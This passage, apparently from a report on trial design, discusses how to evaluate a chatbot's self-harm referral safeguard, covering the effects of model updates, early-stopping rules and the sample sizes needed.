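Finally, the company will probably update the underlying model during the study. Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and in every case the newer one stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals from the user. In both OpenAI pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. An update could therefore change the existing referral unintentionally. If both groups get each update on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the result becomes an average across model versions. If a feature prevented 10% of self-harm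 for half the study and none after an update, the study would show a reduction of about 5%. The company should record which model each person used, keep the safeguard's instructions fixed and test its replies after every update. It should also state in advance, in the published plan, how large a change would end the trial of one version and start another.

### Stopping early if the safeguard does harm

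The plan should also set rules for stopping early. Simon and colleagues decided to check three times a year for evidence that either programme was increasing self-harm, and not to check early for benefit. They chose this schedule because records of an attempt could take three months or more to arrive, and reviewing individual cases couldn't show whether a programme had caused the attempt. Both limits would also apply to a chatbot study. Death records are also slow, so the final analysis should wait until well after the last person's 12 months are over.

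The comparison group would need about 200 cases of self-harm to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a 29% increase, the size of the increase in SPOT's skills training group. It would need about 1,600 cases for the same chance of detecting a 10% reduction. An independent committee that sees the results by group could therefore stop a dangerous version after roughly an eighth of the cases needed for the full study.
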